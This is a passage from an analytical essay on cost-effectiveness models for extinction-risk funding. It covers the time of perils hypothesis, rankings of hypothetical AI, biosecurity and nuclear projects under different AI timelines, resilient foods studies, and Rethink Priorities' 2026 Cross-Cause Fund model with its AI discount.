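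Shiller conceded that the tool underestimates the expected value of the far future, but pointed out that users can enter very fast expansion and a quintillion minds per star. Stein-Perlman later narrowed the complaint, saying that malaria programmes and other near-term work also affect the distant future, so the true ratio between the two kinds of work isn't 10²⁰. Stein-Perlman's remaining objection was that the tool leaves those effects out, so its comparison could still be wrong by a factor of 10²⁰.

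Vasco Grilo questioned the figure of 10⁷⁰ lives. With the present population of about 10¹⁰ and lifespans of about a hundred years, that many lives would require an extinction risk of 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts at 6%. Stein-Perlman expected a much larger population and was highly confident that the risk would be basically zero after 2050 or once technology matured. Stein-Perlman argued that even if that confidence were misplaced, a low probability multiplied by 10⁷⁰ is still about 10⁷⁰.

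Grilo answered that people notice astronomical benefits more readily than astronomically small probabilities. They might consider a future of 10⁷⁰ lives about as likely as one of 10⁵⁰ because they cannot intuitively grasp the difference. In one common type of distribution, a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, the probability density at 10⁷⁰ is 10⁴⁰ times lower than at 10⁵⁰.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a range of futures around 10⁷⁰ is also 10²⁰ times as wide as the corresponding range around 10⁵⁰, which makes it only 10²⁰ times less likely. Each future in it is worth 10²⁰ times as much, so the two ranges contribute equally to the expected value. With a slightly higher tail index, the larger futures contribute little to the expected value, and with a slightly lower one they dominate it. Grilo acknowledged that any choice of distribution here is somewhat arbitrary,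 and urged caution when priorities depend on such choices. That seems right, and it applies equally to Stein-Perlman's estimate.

Grilo's other doubt was about how easily people can increase the expected future, which Grilo thought was the important question. Grilo accepted that this future may be astronomically large, at least 10¹⁵ lives. If economic growth affects the risk from AI, then many global health projects change that risk too, for better or worse. Grilo thought there was perhaps a 90% chance that a fund for long-term work beats GiveWell's top charities by less than a factor of 10¹⁰. Even so, Grilo was donating to that fund.

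Another commenter replied that the dangerous period is probably very short compared with the future. A technological singularity would make this plausible, because if AI can improve itself and compress centuries of progress into years, humanity will soon either die out or have the means to prevent later catastrophes. Most of the risk humanity will ever face would then fall within the next few decades or centuries, when people alive today have a better chance of reducing it.

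Grilo answered first that a short risk period doesn't determine the risk afterwards, which could be 0.1% or 10⁻¹⁰ per year in 2300. His second answer was that a singularity would also make the world change faster, so a project's effects would be harder to predict, and this might cancel the advantage of being close to the danger. The first answer is hard to dispute. An early end to the risk period adds little to the value of survival by itself, and most of that value depends on the residual risk.

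### Is a small chance enough?

Defenders of astronomical value often say that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't need to be likely. Even with a one in a million chance that it is true, the expected value is enormous if the future would then be vast. Thorstad concedes that this is correct on many assumptions, but gives several reasons why it may not be enough.

Thorstad argues that uncertainties compound. Suppose the best long-term project looks 10¹⁵ times as good as the best near-term one. Someone who gives the time of perils a probability of 1 in 100,000 should lower that advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the underlying moral theory might reduce it by another factor of ten, and so might the possibility that the future will be bad. Thorstad concludes that the case for long-term work can absorb fewer of these reductions than people think, but he doesn't claim that they refute it.

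Thorstad also stresses that the relevant probability is that risk will drop by a factor of 10,000 and never rise again. It is much easier to believe that risk will drop for a while and then flare up occasionally. Without AI, Thorstad sees little reason to expect a permanent drop, because humanity will go on inventing destructive technologies and choosing irresponsible leaders.

The last reason is that few quantities in nature rise sharply, then fall almost to zero and stay there forever. Without a positive argument for this pattern, Thorstad would give it a probability below one in a million, perhaps below one in a billion.

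One commenter thought that even 1 in 100,000 was far too low, and offered to bet $2,000 to $1 that within ten years Thorstad would consider the time of perils more likely than not. The commenter argued that the surprising event has already happened, since risk was low for most of human history and then jumped, and that a return to a low level would be hardly stranger than staying at the new one. Another reader disagreed, because if big jumps are rare, we should expect the present level to last. The first commenter conceded that such arguments might bring the probability of a return down to between 10% and 0.1%, which is still at least a hundred times Thorstad's example.

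How much a small probability of a time of perils raises the project's value depends heavily on growth. In Muñoz Morán's results with no growth, a 1% chance of a time of perils and a 99% chance of constant risk make the project only 17% more valuable than it would be if constant risk were certain. With cubic growth, the same 1% chance makes it about 1,600 times as valuable.

A modeller who wants to include such a chance has to calculate the project's value separately in each possible world and then average the results. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% forever or 0.1% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century in both worlds. But multiplying the average reduction in risk (about one percentage point) by the average value of survival (about 500 centuries) gives five centuries, which is fifty times too much. That calculation combines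 the large risk of one world with the long future of the other, and the two occur together only in a time of perils.

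## Which inputs decide the ranking of AI, biosecurity and nuclear projects

Clatterbuck splits the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction into the change in the probability of a catastrophe, the value of the future, and the cost. If humanity survives 2035, the years that follow are worth the same whether a project prevented the release of an engineered virus or a nuclear war. The value of the future therefore drops out when a funder compares projects to prevent extinction with each other.

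Let Δ be the fall in extinction risk that a project causes, C its cost and V the value of survival. The project is worth ΔV/C per dollar. If a biosecurity project has Δ₁ and C₁, and an AI project has Δ₂ and C₂, then:

(Δ₁V/C₁) ÷ (Δ₂V/C₂) = (Δ₁/C₁) ÷ (Δ₂/C₂)

People who agree about the risks should therefore rank the two projects in the same order, even if one expects 500 more years like the present and another expects a million.

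For pandemics and nuclear war, which threaten humanity every year, the fall in risk is roughly:

Δ = annual risk × fraction removed × effective years × (chance of helping − chance of backfiring)

The bracketed term assumes that a backfire adds as much risk as a success removes. Effective years don't apply to a one-off risk from AI, so an AI project gets full credit if its results are ready and still apply when AI arrives, and none otherwise.

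### What the value of survival does decide

The value of survival matters when a funder compares extinction-risk work with global health or animal welfare. The hypothetical biosecurity project from the discussion of AI timelines lowers extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points if AI arrives in 13 years. If the project costs $100 million and each year of the world's survival provides 6.8 billion healthy life years, it averts 3.4 DALYs per $1,000 for every year that survival is worth. That is 510 DALYs per $1,000 if survival is worth 150 years and 34,000 if it is worth 10,000 years.

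Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool put GiveWell's standard for health grants at 21 DALYs per $1,000 and direct cash transfers at 2. The team considered such figures accurate only to about an order of magnitude. On these numbers, the biosecurity project beats GiveWell's standard if survival is worth more than about six years. But this hypothetical project is a good one. It removes 5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, and the estimates in Clatterbuck's surveys range from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1, survival would have to be worth about 310 years for the project to beat the standard.

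The tool's developers found that, with a distant time horizon, extinction-risk projects had far higher expected value than everything else. Almost any probability of fast expansion through space was enough to produce this result. Shiller argued in the comments that beyond some point the exact return hardly matters, because a donor's decision then depends on how they feel about the risk of achieving nothing.

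One reader pointed out that the tool counts up to a thousand years of benefits from preventing extinction but takes a health programme's benefit as given. The reader cited an estimate that each dollar of cash transfers produces $2.50 of extra output in the local economy, which might put that economy on a faster growth path. Shiller replied that the team had modelled the kind of value people usually ascribe to each cause, and that adding side effects would make the results depend heavily on which ones it chose. That approach is reasonable for a first model, but it means that a longer horizon raises the score only for extinction prevention. This problem mostly doesn't affect comparisons between AI, biosecurity and nuclear work.

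### Three projects, three arrival dates

The biosecurity project removes 1% of an annual risk of 0.05%, starts to work after three years and lasts for twenty. Two invented projects of equal cost serve as comparisons. The nuclear project removes 2% of an annual risk of 0.01%, starts to work after one year and lasts for ten. The AI safety project removes 0.05% of a one-off 10% risk. Its results take two years to produce and then stay useful until AI arrives. In this example, AI's arrival ends the danger from pandemics and nuclear war, and no project backfires.

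The table shows the fall in extinction risk in percentage points.

| AI arrives in | Biosecurity | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| 13 years | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 30 years | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The AI project does five times as much good as the biosecurity project if AI arrives in 5 years, the same amount if AI arrives in 13 years, and half as much if AI arrives in 30 years.

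Very short timelines don't necessarily favour AI safety work, because the AI project achieves nothing if AI arrives before its two-year lag is over. If AI arrived in eighteen months, only the nuclear project would have reduced risk, and by just 0.0001 percentage points. Because it starts sooner, the nuclear project also beats the biosecurity project if AI arrives within about four years and four months.

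The forecasts from late 2026 lead to different rankings of these projects. Under the forecast of the expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, the biosecurity project has about 16 effective years and lowers risk by 0.008 percentage points. The AI project lowers it by at most about 0.004 points, because the panel gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and the project prevents nothing if AGI never arrives. Under Erdil's forecast, the biosecurity project has 5 to 13 effective years and lowers risk by 0.0025 to 0.0065 points, so either project could rank first. Kokotajlo gives AGI a chance of over 50% of arriving before 2029, which removes more than half the value of both projects if the money arrives at the start of 2027. Their order then depends on when AGI arrives in the remaining cases, and the AI project ranks first if that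 is within a few years of 2029.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table gives the order of the projects, best first, after a single change. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Change | AI in 5 years | AI in 13 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI, biosecurity, nuclear | AI = biosecurity, nuclear | Biosecurity, AI, nuclear |
| Biosecurity effect lasts 5 years, not 20 | Same | AI, biosecurity, nuclear | AI, biosecurity, nuclear |
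| Nuclear effect lasts 20 years, not 10 | Same | Same | Same |
| Nuclear project removes 10%, not 2% | AI, nuclear, biosecurity | Nuclear, AI = biosecurity | Biosecurity = nuclear, AI |
| One-off AI risk is 1%, not 10% | Biosecurity, nuclear, AI | Biosecurity, nuclear, AI | Biosecurity, nuclear, AI |
| AI project needs 6 years, not 2 | Biosecurity, nuclear, AI | Same | Same |
| Biosecurity project starts at once | Same | Biosecurity, AI, nuclear | Same |

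Persistence, or how long a project's effect lasts, matters only if AI is far enough away for the effect to end first. The lag before the effect begins matters mostly when AI is close. The size of the risk and the fraction of it that the project removes matter on any timeline, because they multiply the whole result. Reducing either one tenfold for the AI project moves it to the bottom of the ranking whatever the timeline.

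Errors of that size are easy to make. The $100 million AI project removes 5 basis points of risk per billion dollars. Across the surveyed range, it would lower risk by between 0.0001 percentage points, which would rank it last in every column, and 0.01 percentage points, which would rank it first or tied for first in every column.

The AI project's net effect also depends on its chance of backfiring. If it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, as the tool assumes for its AI megaproject, its net effect falls from 0.005 to 0.002 percentage points. With a 55–45 split it falls to 0.0005, the same as cutting the AI risk tenfold. Clatterbuck similarly concludes from Rethink Priorities' work that a project that would remove a very large amount of risk can be cost-effective despite poor odds of success and a fair chance of backfire, but that these odds become extremely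 important when the reductions are more realistic.

Clatterbuck also offers explicitly speculative guesses about which projects could backfire. Protective equipment and air filtration seem safe. Faster vaccine development carries some danger, because the same technology might help people engineer viruses. Hunting for dangerous viruses, or making them to study them, could be disastrous if the results reached the wrong people. In AI, governance and evaluations look safer than a pause, which might let less scrupulous developers get ahead. A measure to prevent nuclear war might make it more likely, because the people involved react to each other in complicated ways. If these guesses are right, the chance of backfire varies about as much within a cause as between causes, so a funder can't use one figure for all of biosecurity.

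### Why the cancellation is only approximate

If there is still a 10% one-off risk from AI to come, preventing a pandemic is worth about a tenth less than preventing an equally likely AI catastrophe. The date of the danger also matters a little if the model has a short horizon. For example, if it counts only the next 150 years, averting extinction in year 5 saves 145 years, while averting it in year 30 saves 120.

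The cancellation can also fail when the timeline is uncertain. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 30, the biosecurity project lowers risk by 0.0055 percentage points on average, against 0.005 for the AI project. Most of the biosecurity project's benefit comes if AI arrives late, so the AI project moves ahead if survival is worth over 20% less with late arrival than with early arrival. At Muñoz Morán's annual risk of 0.2229%, 25 more dangerous years reduce the value of survival by about 5%, so the biosecurity project stays ahead. The ranking could change for a funder who thinks a long wait for AI is much more dangerous than that.

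These corrections are small compared with tenfold differences in the risks themselves. Projects that change what kind of future humanity gets need a much larger correction. Clatterbuck notes that the value of the future varies by a factor of 110 million between scenarios in Muñoz Morán's results, and suggests that how humanity persists might matter more than whether it does. An AI project that made the better scenarios more likely would have a different V from a vaccine programme, and comparing the two only on extinction risk would miss most of the AI project's value.

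### Disasters that people survive

The value of survival also does not cancel when a project prevents disasters short of extinction. The project's total value is then ΔV + D, where D is the number of life-years it saves by preventing those disasters. A longer future raises ΔV but does not change D.

Over a thousand-year horizon, the extinction of 8 billion people would eliminate about 8 trillion life-years. A disaster that kills 100 million people with 50 years left to live each would eliminate 5 billion. If a project reduces both risks by the same fraction, the smaller disasters account for more of its value when they are over 1,600 times as frequent as extinction.

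For the invented biosecurity project, with an annual extinction risk of 0.05%, disasters with 100 million deaths would have to happen in four years out of five to matter as much as extinction, so extinction supplies most of the value. The threshold is much lower for natural disasters. Ord estimates all natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that level, disasters with 100 million deaths supply most of the value if they happen more than once in about 600 years.

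Shiller also pointed to smaller disasters to explain why a natural-disaster project scored about as well as the AI projects in the 2023 tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a natural-disaster project averts 600 DALYs per $1,000 through smaller disasters and 10 by preventing extinction, while an AI project averts 500, all by preventing extinction. The natural-disaster project leads by 610 to 500. If a longer horizon makes survival ten times as valuable, the AI project leads by 5,000 to 700. So a funder has to choose a horizon to rank these two projects.

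The score of OscarD's small biosecurity project also hardly changed with a longer future, but probably because the simulation found no case of averted extinction. With enough samples, the simulation would have produced a nonzero ΔV that grew with the horizon. The natural-disaster result can occur without this sampling error, because over a thousand years D can be larger than ΔV even in a perfect calculation.

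Some projects are also safer to fund because they help in smaller disasters. Clatterbuck notes that protective equipment and air filtration do good even if no extinction-level pandemic ever threatens, which should appeal to donors who dislike the risk that their money will achieve nothing.

### A published estimate for biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculated the cost of saving a year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk removed. They priced a century of better health systems worldwide at $250 billion. The World Bank had estimated that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimal standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the spending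 would remove only 1% of extinction risk, because anyone who designed a pathogen that dangerous would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

They had no record of N, so they estimated it in three ways. The first was an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. The second started from an official-style risk assessment of American laboratory research, which put the chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include other countries, and guessed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. The third extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Biological and chemical attacks become about three times rarer for each tenfold rise in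 deaths, and the paper extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people.

The results run from 0.00016% to 2% per century, a range of more than 12,000 to 1. The choice of estimate affects the ranking far more than the AI timeline does. With the survey's 2%, or about 0.02% a year, the hypothetical biosecurity project ranks below the AI project at all three arrival dates. With the highest laboratory estimate, 0.00008% a year, and AI arriving in 13 years, it prevents about one six-hundredth as much extinction risk as the AI project, a gap too large for any change in the arrival date to close.

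Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the laboratory and extrapolation estimates conservative, because historical data leave out the main concern, that technology may make advanced bioweapons much easier to build. These estimates are therefore weak evidence that the risk is that low. The survey is also weak evidence, since its participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes and nobody had tested their judgement.

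Thorstad's corrections raise the paper's costs per year of life, but Thorstad miscopied the lowest survey figure, 0.05% per century, as 0.5%. With the right figure, the highest corrected cost for the survey estimate is about $10,000 per year of life at a total risk of 20% per century, not $1,000. The error made Thorstad's case look weaker than it is.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also conclude that preventing extinction is at least a hundred times as cost-effective as preventing smaller biological attacks. However, the largest attack in that comparison kills 100,000 people, while the 1918 flu killed more than 50 million. If a pandemic the size of the 1918 flu happens once a century, each victim loses 50 years of life, and better health systems prevent a fifth of the deaths, the same $250 billion saves a year of life for $500. This is within the laboratory estimate's range of $31 to $1,600 for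 preventing extinction. Thorstad's corrections raise that estimate to at least $3,000, and ordinary pandemics then account for most of the programme's value.

The paper repeats its calculation with a discount rate, for governments that care mainly about people alive now and in the near future. At 5% a year, the survey estimate gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for medical care. The laboratory estimate gives $330,000 to $16 million, so whether the programme meets that threshold depends on how likely extinction is.

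### Counting only the next few generations

According to Clatterbuck, Laura Duffy's report for the CURVE series counts only the next 120 to 180 years and assumes that the population and the value of each life stay about the same as today. Duffy varied the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of a bad effect relative to a good one, and the number of basis points of risk removed per billion dollars.

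Projects that remove less than 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars came out roughly comparable to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, but the comparison is loose. Over 150 years, removing 1.5 basis points per billion dollars averts about 150 DALYs per $1,000, seven times the tool's figure for GiveWell's standard. Projects with larger reductions were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as bednets. The advantage was bigger only in scenarios that Duffy judged implausible, where it ranged from about 330 to about 3,500 times. Cage-free hen campaigns did at least as well as extinction-risk work in every plausible scenario, if one accepts Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer.

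Duffy's scenarios don't specify whether the money goes to AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons. Valuing a basis point of risk reduction doesn't require that detail, because within one horizon it is worth about the same whatever its source. But without that detail, a funder can't use the scenarios to work out which cause removes the most basis points. An AI timeline would have to enter that comparison through estimates of how much risk a particular project removes before AI arrives.

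### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares planning and research on resilient foods with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Resilient foods are those people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, or protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They could keep people alive after a nuclear war whose smoke blocked the sun for years.

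The model expresses every loss as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, so the size of that potential cancels out when projects are compared and doesn't need to be estimated. Disasters short of extinction also count through their lasting effects, for example if civilisation collapses and never recovers, or if people's values become worse.

The paper has two versions, one based partly on a survey of researchers and one on Sandberg's own judgements. The table shows their average inputs.

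| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 30% | 20% |
| Annual chance of a 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of long-term potential from such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 30% | 30% |
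| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the chance, the loss and the share averted gives the benefit of one year of preparedness. For nuclear war, it is about 0.08% of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.007% in Sandberg's. For the smaller food shortages, it is 0.12% in the survey version and less than 0.0001% in Sandberg's. The shortages therefore account for more than half of the total benefit in the survey version and about 1% in Sandberg's. The two versions disagree over whether a shock like a volcanic eruption, or a war between India and Pakistan, does permanent damage. A 13% loss seems very high for events that humanity would almost certainly survive, and the survey is weak evidence for it. Only 8 of 32 researchers answered, including two of the paper's authors. Four respondents were affiliated with the Alliance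 to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on resilient foods, and the paper acknowledges the likely bias.

The two estimates of the risk from AI average about 5%. The model assumes that there will be about 500 safety researchers by the time AI becomes dangerous, and that doubling their total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Adding one researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually brings 2.3 researchers into the field, including the first.

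Resilient foods win in both versions, but by how much depends on which dollar the funder compares.

| Money for resilient foods | Advantage over AI safety, survey version | Advantage, Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 times | 100 times |
| Average of the whole programme | 20 times | 10 times |
| Last dollar of $100 million | 6 times | 4 times |

The model puts the probability that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety at 98–99%, and at 84–93% for the last dollar of $100 million. The next dollar looks so good because returns diminish as a field grows, and Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods, while they assessed AI safety at a margin of $3 billion. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model also compares funds at the margin. An estimate of the fraction of risk removed per dollar therefore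 goes out of date once other funders change their spending, even if the risk itself has not changed.

*Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gave a 50–88% probability that spending $40 million on planning for a collapse of industry would be more cost-effective than AI safety research.

Denkenberger and colleagues recognised that AI would cut the food programme short, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology. They used 100 years for AI risk, and assumed preparation would stay useful for 5 to 50 years in the survey version and 30 to 150 in Sandberg's, but neither range comes from an AI timeline. If AI arrived five years after the money was spent and ended the danger, preparation that worked at once would be useful for 5 years instead of an average of 20 or 75. For the last dollar,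 the advantage of resilient foods over AI safety would fall from 6 times to about 1.5 in the survey version, and from 4 times to about a quarter in Sandberg's, where AI safety would become the better use of the money. Resilient foods would still be the better use of the next dollar, by about 100 times in the survey version and 7 times in Sandberg's.

This rough adjustment leaves the estimate for AI work unchanged, which probably makes that work look more cost-effective than it is. In the model, each researcher contributes a whole career of work, but someone who joins the field five years before AI arrives has time for only a fraction of that.

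The paper calls its result robust because reversing it for the next dollar required pessimistic values for three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. That test varied only the inputs for resilient foods and kept those for AI safety at their original values. It also did not include a short AI timeline in Sandberg's version, where the most pessimistic figure for the life of the programme was 30 years.

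## The 2026 fund model: one AI multiplier and weights for each period

Rethink Priorities released the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. Anyone can run a version of it with their own beliefs using Donor Compass, an online quiz. Unlike the 2023 tool, which compared individual projects, the new model compares eight grantmaking funds and has one input for AI timelines, a factor that adjusts the value of work outside AI safety.

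Two of the eight funds work on global health and three on farmed animals. The other three are Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity.

### From simulations to a split of $200 million

For each fund, researchers first run thousands to millions of simulations of what it achieves with $1 million. They record the results in units that suit the fund's work, such as human life-years or years of chicken suffering averted. They also sort the results by when the benefits occur: within 5 years, in 5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 100, 100 to 500, or later.

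The next step is to define worldviews, which in this model are sets of assumptions about how much each kind of outcome matters, how much each period counts, and how to treat risk. Rethink Priorities used 14 at launch and gave each a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

For each kind of effect, a fund's score under a worldview is:

score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

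Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with data from March 2026. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years per $1 million in the first period, 910, 325 and 65 in the next three, and none after a hundred years. With period weights that fall from 1 to 0.1, the weighted total is about 12,900. Reduced disability and higher incomes raise GiveWell's total score to about 20,000.

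The model then has to combine conflicting worldviews. Suppose a donor gives 20% credence to a worldview that favours biosecurity and 80% to one that favours GiveWell. One method divides the money in proportion to credence, so $10 million becomes $2 million for biosecurity and $8 million for GiveWell. Another averages the scores across worldviews, weighted by credence, and funds whatever scores highest. In the walkthrough's example, this method sends all $10 million to biosecurity, because its score is so large that it still comes top after being multiplied by 0.2. Rethink Priorities doesn't think any single method is correct, so it runs several, including forms of bargaining between worldviews, and averages the allocations.

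The model allocates the budget in steps of $2 million. Each grant lowers the value of the next dollar to the same fund, so another fund eventually becomes the better choice. In the walkthrough's example with a single worldview, which counts only benefits to humans and maximises expected value, all of a $10 million budget goes to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, $60 million goes to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to nuclear work.

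The Cross-Cause Fund assumes a budget of $200 million, although its first round paid out a little over $700,000. Rethink Priorities justifies this by treating each gift as part of the giving of a "megadonor". That makes sense if other large donors divide their money in a similar way. If they don't, a small fund might do more good by looking for the best use of the next $700,000, which could well be giving it all to a single fund.

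### How much of the far future counts

In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch post, Clara Torres Latorre asked whether everything depends on giving the last period, after year 500, a weight of zero or any other number. Laura Duffy, one of the modellers, replied that the allocations can be sensitive to that choice.

In the walkthrough's figures, work to prevent extinction has an effect of about 10³² life-years in the last period. For a donor who maximises expected value, biosecurity beats GiveWell at any weight on that period above roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Choosing a weight of 0.1 or 0.5 therefore doesn't change which of the two ranks first.

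The 10³² figure also implies that survival is enormously valuable. Even at the top of the range in Clatterbuck's surveys, $1 million removes only a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. To reach 10³², the expected future would have to contain about 10³⁸ life-years, compared with about 8 trillion over the 2023 tool's default horizon.

Duffy replied that the fund doesn't rely on one set of period weights. In five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, nothing more than 100 years from now counts. Attitudes to risk can also limit the effect. A very risk-averse donor who gives the last period a weight of 1% might avoid some work on extinction risk, because a project that backfires could permanently harm the same vast future.

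How well the first safeguard works depends on how the model combines the worldviews. If each worldview directs its own share of the money, far-future value doesn't affect how that 30% is spent. If the model averages raw scores, the much larger scores from the other worldviews dominate the result. The fund uses a mix of methods, so the effect falls somewhere in between.

Other commenters thought the far future shouldn't be in the model at all. Nick Laing wrote that people are too clueless about the world in 500 years to model it. Vasco Grilo asked why Rethink Priorities includes far-future effects but leaves out the effects of farm reforms on soil animals such as ants and termites, since both are very uncertain. Duffy replied that researchers already have frameworks for modelling extinction and broadly agree that preventing it is good, whereas nobody knows whether farm reforms help or harm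 soil animals. This is a fair reason to treat the two differently, but agreement that preventing extinction is good doesn't support any particular number of life-years.

### The assumption that risk will fall

The model's estimates for AI, biosecurity and nuclear work largely assume a time of perils. Duffy called this a weakness, since risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. The team chose the assumption partly because it makes the far future tractable, and partly to represent the field in a way that people working in it would consider fair.

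Doubts about this assumption would change little for a donor who maximises expected value. If there were only a 1% chance of a time of perils, and the far future were worth nothing otherwise, biosecurity's score would fall from about 10³¹ to 10²⁹, still far above GiveWell's 20,000. The ranking of AI, biosecurity and nuclear work would stay the same, because a lower value of survival would reduce all three scores by roughly the same proportion.

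The doubts matter more to a donor who distrusts extreme results. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines several attitudes to risk, including one called "upside skeptical". This attitude gives full weight to the lowest 97.5% of simulated results, then rapidly reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. If only one simulation in a hundred contained a time of perils, nearly all of its benefits would fall among the results to which such a donor gives little or no weight.

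### Forty per cent off everything except AI

At launch, the model cut the score of every fund outside AI safety, including those for biosecurity and nuclear work, by 40%. The fund's published split then gave 46% to animal welfare. Chris Leong doubted that figure given the speed of AI progress, and asked whether the cut covered only the chance of extinction or also the possibility that AI makes today's charities irrelevant.

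Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, answered that it covers both and that 40% seemed large enough. Davis added that donating to an animal fund doesn't commit the fund to today's projects. AI might make some of those projects pointless, but it might also make it much cheaper to monitor how farms treat animals. Leong suspected that organisations are slower to adapt than this suggests.

Davis settled on 40% using personal judgement, after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. Davis called the figure an approximation without a rigorous model and hoped to replace it with one from a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's answers. Nobody published the AI arrival dates those people had in mind, so a donor with a different timeline can't work out how far to adjust the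 figure.

Leong also suspected that biosecurity staff could move to new problems more easily than people who work on animal welfare. Davis thought this was possible and gave two further reasons to treat biosecurity differently: some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe involve pathogens, and measures such as stockpiling protective equipment would help against those too. Davis could imagine separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear work in later versions.

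Together with the fact that no single multiplier suits both fast and slow projects, these reasons make a common 40% hard to defend.

### Why a 90% discount barely helps AI

Raising the discount from 40% to 90% makes AI safety six times as attractive relative to everything else, but Davis reported that it doesn't give AI much more money. It also reduces the total for global catastrophic risks, the category that contains AI, biosecurity and nuclear work.

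The walkthrough's scores help explain the first result. They date from March, before the launch, and use an illustrative worldview rather than the fund's own 14. The table gives them in units of 10³⁰. The discount columns show the expected values from the first column reduced by 40% or 90%.

| Fund | Expected value | With 40% off non-AI work | With 90% off | Upside sceptical, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
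| Sentinel Bio | 11.2 | 6.7 | 1.12 | −0.52 |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | 11.1 | 6.7 | 1.11 | −0.52 |
| Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −27.1 |

Biosecurity and nuclear work start with about ten times the AI fund's score. A 40% cut leaves them with about six times its score, and after a 90% cut they are still slightly higher. After the 90% cut, a large budget would include some money for the AI fund, because grants to the other two would reduce their returns.

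An upside-sceptical donor wouldn't fund AI safety at any of these discounts, because the AI fund's score is negative and GiveWell's stays positive even after a 90% cut. Davis made the more general point that valuing everything else less doesn't make a donor willing to take the risk of funding long shots.

A project can get a negative score even if it is much more likely to help than to harm, although the walkthrough explains the negative scores by saying that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 simulations a project prevents extinction 20 times, causes it 5 times, and otherwise does nothing. The 20 successes are the top 2% of results, and the upside-sceptical weights reduce them to the equivalent of 0.7 successes. The 5 disasters count in full, so the project gets a clearly negative score even though it helps four times as often as it harms.

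The AI fund's expected benefits and harms also nearly cancel. Its upside-sceptical score implies an expected harm of at least 26.5 in its simulations, in the table's units. Its expected value is 1.1, so its expected benefit must be at least 27.6. This is like a project with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. If the harm were 38% smaller, the AI fund would match biosecurity without any discount. So in these data, a moderate change in the chance of backfiring matters about as much to the ranking as a 90% AI discount. When benefits and harms are this close, a few extreme simulations might also decide the result, as they did in the 2023 tool.

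The second result, that global catastrophic risks as a whole receive less, is harder to explain. Davis thought it was probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't be the full explanation, because cutting every non-AI fund by the same percentage doesn't change how biosecurity compares with animal welfare. Within a single worldview, the cut can only move money towards AI, so the total for catastrophic risks should rise or stay the same.

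The fall must therefore come from how the model combines worldviews. For example, some methods rescale each worldview's scores to the same spread before adding them up. When the AI fund's score rises to match the other two, the rescaled scores of all three are less far above those of the remaining funds, and an animal fund that another worldview favours could then score higher overall. Davis mentioned interactions between risk attitudes, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and the methods of combining worldviews, but published no breakdown.

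The test suggests that AI timelines affect this model much less than they affect a simple comparison of projects. Among the three invented projects earlier, moving AI's arrival from 30 years away to 5 put the AI project first. In the fund model, a sixfold change does little, because the AI fund starts far behind and many worldviews wouldn't support it anyway. Rethink Priorities likewise considers beliefs about animals, risk and cluelessness at least as important to an allocation as cost-effectiveness.

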